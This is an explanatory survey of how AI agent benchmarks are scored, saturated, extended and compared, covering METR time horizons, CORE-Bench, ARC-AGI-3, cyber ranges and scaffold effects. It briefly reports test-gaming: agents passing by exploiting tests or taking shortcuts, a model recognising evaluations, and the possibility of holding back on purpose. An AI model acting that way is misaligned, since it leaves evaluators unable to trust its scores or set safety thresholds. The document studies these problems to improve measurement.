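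$G$ is a pass/fail gate, equal to 1 if the solution is acceptable (here, if the query returns the right rows) and 0 otherwise. $J$ is the quantity that the task measures, such as runtime. $J_{\text{base}}$ is its value for a baseline, such as the original query, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is its value for a strong reference solution, such as an expert's. A task's score can't fall below 0 or exceed 3, and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

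Suppose the original query takes 80 seconds and the expert's version takes 20.

| Agent's query | Ratio of logarithms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | −0.16 | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 second | 3.16 | 3 |
| 10 seconds, wrong rows | 1.5 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 20 seconds, the third, fourth and fifth queries would all get the same score.

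The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't change if someone measures runtime in minutes instead of seconds, so it can only be a function $f(x)$ of the ratio $x=J/J_{\text{base}}$. When an agent makes two improvements in a row, their scores should add up, so $f(xy)=f(x)+f(y)$. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of $\log x$. Dividing by $\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})$ gives the reference a score of 1.

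The upper limit of 3 is a convention, but some limit is necessary. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about making existing software faster, has a task on which the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a limit, an agent that doubled the speed would score $\log 2/\log 1.001\approx693$ on that task.

### Where grading helps

ALE-Bench consists of 40 optimisation contests, in which entrants are ranked by the quality of their solutions. Its official graded score, contest performance, splits the top ten of 145 models into three statistical tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu rescored the same attempts as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the bar. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten fell into one tier, even though just under half of all attempts passed.

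The lost information was in how far attempts beat the median human. Giving partial credit to attempts that fell short of the median, but no extra credit for beating it, left the top ten tied. Giving credit only for the margin above the median recovered all three tiers. ALE-Bench never had a pass/fail grader, though, so the experiment shows how much information such a grader can discard, not that graded scoring has restored a benchmark's ability to tell systems apart in practice.

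The usual alternative to a graded score is a higher pass threshold. When attempts had to match the contest winner to pass, the top ten models released in 2026 split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. A threshold tuned to separate the earlier models left the 2026 top ten tied. The graded score separated both generations on a single scale, splitting the earlier top ten into two tiers and the 2026 top ten into three. Someone who only wanted to rank the latest models could use the higher threshold. A real successor to a benchmark would also include new tasks, which this comparison leaves out.

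Results on the other benchmarks were less favourable. The table gives the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 48% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 71% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
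| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 11% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's task suite | 4% | 3 | 3 | not available |

Graded scores helped when pass/fail had stopped separating the leading models and many attempts beat the reference. On MLE-bench, pass/fail already separated the leaders, and a few extreme competition scores blurred the differences. METR's published results stop at the reference, so nobody can test what credit for beating it would add. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous but produced only one tier, because failed tasks dominate the type of average it uses. How a benchmark combines its scores can therefore matter as much as whether those scores are graded.

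Dong, Zhan and Hu also ran new attempts at 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, after changing each test to print the quantity it had been discarding. Four models each made three attempts at every task, for a total of 156 attempts costing about $115. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scoring. All three passed every attempt at a task about speeding up portfolio calculations, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two.

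The printed quantities differed widely between models on individual tasks, but they did not rank the models much better than pass/fail did. Across all 13 tasks, pass/fail separated three of the six pairs of models and the printed quantities separated four. The additional pair, Opus 5 and Gemini, could no longer be separated when the comparison used only passing attempts. Three attempts per task are too few to settle the order of the models.

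Many tasks also have no quantity to score beyond pass or fail. Of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, 18 compare a quantity with a threshold. Dong, Zhan and Hu found no such tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. A flight booking, for example, is either right or wrong. Developers can sometimes rewrite a task around a quantity, as SWE-fficiency does with code repositories, but the new task may test a different skill. Documents that people or models mark against a rubric, like those in GDPval, have neither a firm pass/fail test nor a single number to improve.

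A weak gate also does more harm under a graded score. On a 40-task benchmark, one attempt that passes by cheating can add 2.5 points under pass/fail but up to 7.5 under the graded score. But the printed numbers can help expose cheating. In the new runs, two GPT-5.3-Codex attempts passed by exploiting the test, and both had conspicuous values.

### Keeping cost separate

Agents with similar pass rates can use very different amounts of computing. Six of the ten agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 recorded their token use, and the median per attempt varied by a factor of 7.3. Dong, Zhan and Hu could estimate costs for four of them, and the median cost per attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The agent with the cheapest attempts used the model with the highest price per token, so comparing token prices alone would have been misleading.

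One recommendation is to report cost beside quality and never blend the two. Combining them on ALE-Bench produced a ranking that mostly reflected cost. Among the later models, this ranking had a correlation of −0.35 with human-style contest ratings, so models with higher contest ratings tended to rank lower. The order also depended on an arbitrary weight, and changing it from 0.5 to 2 reversed 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

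### Passing once and passing every time

If an agent passes a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, then over $k$ attempts

$$P(\text{at least one pass})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{every attempt passes})=p^k.$$

Papers usually call the chance of passing at least one of $k$ attempts pass@k, and the chance of passing all $k$ pass^k. At a pass rate of 90%, an agent is almost certain to pass at least once in eight attempts, but it passes all eight only $0.9^8\approx43\%$ of the time. Pass@k is relevant when something can easily pick out the good attempt, as a proof checker can. Pass^k matters to an airline whose agent issues refunds unattended, because each customer gets one attempt.

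The 43% figure applies when every task has a 90% pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that applying the formulas to an average pass rate generally gives the wrong answer. An agent that always passes nine out of ten tasks and always fails the other also averages 90%, but it passes 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. The correct method is to calculate the figure for each task and then average the results.

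Even for one task, raising the observed pass rate to the $k$th power tends to overstate reliability. If 18 of 20 attempts passed, the better estimate for eight in a row is the chance that eight attempts drawn from those 20 include neither failure:

$$\binom{18}{8}\bigg/\binom{20}{8}\approx35\%.$$

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and Kimi-K3 passed 57.4%, a gap of about 9 points. The models differed more in dependability. Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 did so on 17.6%, a gap of about 30 points.

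The table adds three further agents, two of them from the repeated SWE-bench Verified runs of Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Agent | Attempts considered | At least one pass | Average | Every attempt passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for coding | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 89.4% | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Running each task several times can also help show what training has changed. Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning, and its average on the business tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. But Milletarì and Kundu found no significant change in how many tasks the model solved at least once in five attempts. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

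Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months on customer-service tasks and on research questions that require web browsing. Their reliability score combines consistency, resistance to faults and rewording, and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence. The score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research questions. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable without supervision.

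Scoring agents on consecutive passes doesn't by itself make close agents easier to rank. An agent with a 99% pass rate on every task passes eight times in a row 92% of the time, and one with a 95% rate does so 66% of the time, so a 4-point gap grows to 26 points. But the margin of error grows by about the same factor. The extra attempts make the comparison more precise, and scoring consecutive passes makes it more relevant to someone who has to rely on the agent.

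### What remained to learn from CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results by running a paper's own code. In its Hard version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no ready-made software setup. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new. Its developers declared it solved in December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching from their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, to Anthropic's Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

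Nadgir and colleagues kept studying the benchmark after agents had solved it. They used language models to search records of the agents' attempts for suspicious cases, then checked those by hand. Fifteen of the 45 tasks contained errors: seven in the grading, four that made the task unsolvable, three in the question and one in the reference answer. Twenty tasks had shortcuts. One asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 needed attention. Weaker agents had rarely exposed these faults because conflicting software versions stopped them first.

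The researchers removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to produce CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The new version was still saturated. One agent scored 100%, and several others missed only one task. The changes made the scores more believable, but accuracy separated the leading agents no better than before.

They then assembled 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, to test whether agents had merely adapted to the benchmark's original fields. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%, and the top five were statistically tied. This is only weak evidence against narrow adaptation, because with 19 tasks the 95% interval around a perfect score extends down to 83%. The last round of repairs also covered only tasks that agents had failed, which tends to raise scores.

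**Reliability.** Five agents repeated the v1.1 tasks five times, and the most accurate was also the most consistent, partly because an agent that nearly always passes has little room to be inconsistent. The agents passed 93% of the time, but afterwards rated their chance of having succeeded at 32% on average. They were less confident when more of their commands had failed, although failed commands had no relation to the final result. No agent was better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, so a user couldn't rely on stated confidence to decide what to check.

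GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4% at high reasoning effort, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. On the older Hard version, newer models could score higher and cost less. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists Opus 4.5 at 78% for $87 and the earlier Opus 4.1 at 42% for $332. These costs exclude discounts for reused text, according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

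**Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 scored 95% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6, however, scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code, so neither kind of scaffold was better for every model. GPT-5.4 read answers from images of plots in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. It often did this after giving up on the paper's code, and it worked only about half the time. Scaffolds don't always have such large effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product outperformed METR's own scaffolds in tests of how long a task two models could complete.

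Equal scores could also hide different abilities. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and a scaffold called OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Agents that repaired the fault in a paper's code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was nearly the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, which suggests it didn't arise mainly because harder problems prompted more rewrites.

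Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Random assignment decided whether they worked with a GPT-5.4 agent or without generative AI. Across 50 sessions, those without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it (95% interval roughly 1.6 to 2.8). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

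The agent worked alone in 19 of its 25 sessions, so the trial mostly compared an agent with a person, each working alone. The participants were among the study's authors and knew when they had the agent, which could have affected their pace. They also chose papers whose code should run in under 45 minutes, and the machine-learning papers had all won awards. The trial is good evidence that the agent saved these five people time on such papers, but it can't be used to estimate the savings for researchers in general.

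### When a harder test is necessary

These results support keeping saturated tests for some purposes. A company choosing between two agents that can both do a job can use these tests to compare their cost, consistency and behavior in its own scaffold.

Tasks that models already pass can't show a laboratory whether its next model could run a month-long research project or break into a well-defended network. If every model passes a test, the result shows only that their abilities exceed what the test requires. A graded score can separate models that all pass, but only by how well they do the same task. An agent that makes a database query 50 times faster hasn't shown that it can design a database. Nadgir and colleagues accept that harder replacement tests may be useful to developers competing on accuracy. Decisions about safeguards also depend on harder tests, because a dangerous ability matters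 most when a model first acquires it.

Even a 95% score on CORE-Bench left such questions open. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce selected results rather than a whole paper, and excludes code that takes more than 45 minutes to run. When its developers declared it solved, they opened a private test set of different papers and announced plans to test agents on real scientific papers at scale.

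## Building harder tests and comparing scores across them

A saturated test gives only a *lower bound* on a model's ability, the minimum it can do. An *upper bound*, a limit on what the model can do, has to come from tasks it fails. Laboratories need upper bounds when they justify releasing a model by arguing that it can't do something dangerous.

OpenAI tests its models against set thresholds of dangerous ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. A convincing success is enough to show that a model meets a threshold, but showing that Sol falls below it requires evidence of tasks that Sol can't do.

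In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of risk in earlier models, which left the company short of evidence for ruling it out in the new one. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. They said no, but outsiders can't check an opinion survey the way they can check a failed test.

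Even an agent that fails every attempt in a test may have a true pass rate well above zero. If it fails 20 attempts out of 20, that rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An agent with a 5% pass rate would fail all 20 attempts about a third of the time, yet it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

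A failure also shows only that a model did not succeed under the conditions of the test. It might succeed with a better scaffold or a larger budget, or it might have recognised the test and held back. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people but initially hard for models. In the first two versions, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version; eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

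The third version replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to learn by acting what each move does and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a low score can reflect inefficient play as well as failure. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test appeared in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. Broken tasks couldn't explain the low scores, because people had solved the games.

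By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard setup therefore understated what the model could do in these games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than Astra, but a table that listed this score beside Astra's 100% would suggest that Astra was ahead under equal conditions.

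Results on the test went from almost no successes to a perfect score in eight months. The test can still compare models on the standard setup, where the best of these scores is 21 points below the maximum. On the adapted setup, it now gives only a lower bound on Astra's ability.

### A practice network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether agents can break into practice computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute also built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with hardened machines and no planted way in.

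OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised its network without help in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The institute notes several limits to this result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the runs measure what the models can do, not what they would do for an ordinary user. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real organisation might notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the agents more initial access than the designers intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do with that extra access, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if Sol had it too. The count also excludes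 unfinished runs.

The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating needs only a lower bound on capability, so a test that the models always pass can support it. But Zero Energy no longer separates the two Astra models by success rate. It also can't show whether active defenders would stop either model, because that requires a network with defenders in it.

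### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR measures agents on a scale that has no built-in maximum. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or security attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert.
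2. The model attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which this chance is one half.

In an analysis of its own statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

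where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty.

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and $\beta=1$ has a predicted success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the model would reach 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they can complete reliably.

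The four hours in a four-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, and someone who already knew the code could be much faster.

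### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing a random selection of tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve. If a model fails only a few of the longest tasks, some of these selections contain hardly any failures. With so few failures to constrain the curve, the fitted horizon becomes very long, which can raise the interval's upper bound.

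In December 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) warned that the intervals, which had historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, were getting wider as models approached the limit of the tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

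METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. Timing people is slow and expensive. Having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded.

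Small changes to the analysis could still move the longest horizons considerably. The table shows how two such changes affected the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, crediting the model with extra passes lowers its 50% horizon, which seems paradoxical. The model occasionally fails very short tasks, and the fitted curve can accommodate those failures only by falling more gradually, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Counting those failures as passes makes the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

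The difference in the third row came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks that involve optimisation, a kind of work Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. METR attributes the difference to the large effect that a few tasks can have on the result. Training on the public tasks could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 hadn't trained on them.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an expert's guess within a factor of four. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which would inflate the best models' horizons. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, so extreme estimates for a few long tasks don't account for most of the result.

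In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### The November 2026 results

METR's next update used new, harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year.

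In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Twenty months later it was 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings, or an average of one every 4.2 months. That is close to METR's figure, although the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did less well on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour horizon therefore applies to tasks whose answers software can check, and records of work inside AI companies show much shorter horizons.

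### Linking scores through shared systems

A harder test makes it possible again to set an upper bound on an agent's ability, but its scores can't be compared directly with scores from the old one. Partly for this reason, only a third of the agent results in the 57 model reports that Dong, Zhan and Hu surveyed could be compared with those for the same laboratory's previous flagship model.

The simplest way to link two tests is to run some of the same systems on both. Dong, Zhan and Hu tried this with ALE-Bench, the set of 40 optimisation contests. They split the contests into an older half and a harder, newer half, then used three reference agents to convert scores from one to the other. The link's accuracy was within 1 to 3 points of what they got by rerunning every old model.

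This was a favourable test, because both halves came from one benchmark and used the same kind of score. Two benchmarks that require different skills would be harder to link. An agent built for speed, for instance, could do better on one than on the other, so the conversion would depend on which reference agents the researchers chose.

Reference systems also have to remain available. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, because some of the others were no longer available and some would have needed major scaffold changes. A model with downloadable weights is a safer reference, since a company can't withdraw copies that testers already hold. For tasks scored by speed, Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend remeasuring the reference solution on the same machine as the agents, so that faster hardware isn't mistaken for a better agent.

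When METR retested old models on its new task suite, its estimates of their time horizons changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated time for the horizon to double, based on models released since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. The models hadn't changed, so comparing new estimates for recent models with old estimates for earlier ones would have mixed progress between models with the effect of changing the suite.

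### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A chain of reference systems also makes it possible to compare two models that were never run on the same test. Suppose model X scores 50% on an old benchmark and Y scores 90%. On a newer one, Y scores 10% and Z scores 50%. Item response theory measures ability in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If both benchmarks discriminate equally well, Y is $\ln 9\approx2.2$ units above X, and Z is 2.2 units above Y. Z is therefore 4.4 units above X and should score about 99% on the old benchmark.

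The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, applies this idea to many benchmarks at once. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit all the scores together. Unlike a time horizon, the index has no outside measure such as human hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that this lets it combine so many benchmarks but makes its numbers harder to interpret.

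Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in early November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a few days later. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

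Each link in a chain adds error. If four links have independent errors of 0.3 units each, the total error is 0.6 units. A link is also less reliable when the shared model scores near the top or bottom of a test. One faulty task in a hundred could lower a model's score from 99% to 98%, which moves it by 0.7 units, while a drop from 50% to 49% moves it by only 0.04. A new benchmark therefore has to be released before the old one is fully saturated, while some models still have middling scores on both.

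The index also sums up each model in one number. If a laboratory trains a model heavily for one of the benchmarks, the model's score there will overstate its general ability, and part of that error will carry over into its index score. Using many benchmarks reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

### Whether the units are equal

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither benchmarks nor scales built from them can show how fast AI is improving. Lewis compares them with a thermometer, on which one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. Nobody has shown that one point on an AI test always represents the same amount of extra ability. A scale with unequal units can still put models in order, but it can't show whether one improvement was twice as large as another or whether progress is speeding up.

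Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results from 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

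Whether every point on an index represents the same amount of improvement matters most for claims of acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied research inside Anthropic and found that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a point near the top of the index required less improvement than a point lower down, steady progress could look like acceleration.

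Nguyen and Fithian found that, outside the flat stretch, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so the flaw affects comparisons with GPT-4 more than comparisons among recent models. Their curve can also help correct the flaw, because it converts human time into difficulty and predicts success on unseen data better than the standard method. But it covers only the old suite, and the same relationship may not hold for much longer tasks.

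The growth rate is also less sensitive to errors in human times than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with several treatments of those times. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies all the times by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope. A stable past trend is also a poor guide to the future. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four statistical models fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

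Agreement between different scales would be further evidence. In Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days. The match is encouraging, but the five-point conversion comes from models in METR's own data, so the two estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, so a fault in one scale is a less likely explanation. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, though, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

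Unequal units are also a poor explanation for an abrupt change. A scale that stretches gradually can bend a straight trend into a curve, but it can't produce a sharp corner at a particular date. However, a corner is hard to distinguish from a curve when scores are noisy and only a few new models appear each year.

Many decisions don't require scores with equal units. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a day-long task can look directly at its success rate on tasks of that length. Similarly, checking a safety threshold requires testing whether the model can do one particular thing.

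### Testing agents for three days

Most tests measure what an agent can do within a fixed time, often an hour or so. An agent that fails in that time might learn from its mistakes and succeed later. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measures improvement over much longer attempts. Its 134 tasks cover fields such as software engineering, scientific research, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task.

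The agent works in one container, where it can run its own tests and revise its work. It can also submit that work to a separate container, which grades it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The system also takes snapshots at fixed intervals and grades them without telling the agent, so researchers can follow its progress between submissions. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns has to remain in its working record or its files.

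Five models made three attempts of 12 hours at each task. The researchers recorded the best score so far at each moment and averaged it over all the tasks. A curve with three parameters fitted the averages closely:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the agent has spent, $S_{\max}$ is the score it would approach with unlimited time, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that score. The curve has the same shape as METR's formula, but $t$ measures the agent's time instead of a person's. With a maximum of 60 points, a midpoint of two hours and $\beta=1$, an agent would have 30 points after two hours, 51 after 12 and 58 after 72. Most of the gain would come early, but a two-hour test would still miss half of the maximum score.

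There is less data on longer attempts. Four models worked on 80 tasks for 28 hours, and only two models worked on 18 tasks for 72 hours. The same kind of curve fitted these results closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.993, where 1 is a perfect fit). This isn't surprising, because the best score so far cannot fall and averaging smooths out sudden jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, and all four had typical errors of about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale.

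Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted average scores over the next 5.5 hours with a typical error of less than one point. This is a harder test of the curves than fitting scores already observed. Such predictions are useful for estimating the results of a longer test, although these extended the time by less than a factor of two.

An agent's best score would rise with more attempts even if it tried things at random, so a rising best score doesn't prove that the agent is learning. ByteDance Seed therefore compared continuous work with independent restarts. Continuous work did better, so the agents benefited from their earlier attempts. Some of that benefit could still be specific to the grader, because repeated feedback on hidden criteria helps an agent fit those criteria.

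*EdgeBench* also estimates that learning speed has doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. Part of this increase may be only apparent, because newer models start with more knowledge and have less to learn.

The average curve is much less informative about any one task. Some agents improved steadily, while others made no progress for hours and then had a breakthrough. A safety tester who stops an agent during such a plateau could mistake a temporary stall for the limit of the agent's ability.

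## What moves a score besides the model

Like the time an agent has to work, the scaffold, the token budget, the machine's memory and the websites the agent visits can all change its score while the model's weights stay the same. A score therefore measures the model, scaffold, budget and environment together. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 44 points higher on CORE-Bench in one scaffold than in another, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the setup.

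### Scaffold and budget

Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of model and scaffold because the scaffold can affect the score so much. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) studied such pairings across nine models and nine benchmarks, in 21,730 rollouts that cost about $40,000. On CORE-Bench Hard and a small version of SWE-bench Verified, they ran each model both in a scaffold designed for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

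Claude models did better with Browser-Use, a scaffold for operating a web browser, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, another such scaffold, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of them would have favoured one company's models. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to test and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their scores were only two points apart. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this difference in cost to the scaffold, but the models and their prices also differed.

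A scaffold can also contain mistakes. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. A scaffold supplied with τ-bench could instead inflate scores, because its worked examples included real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs.

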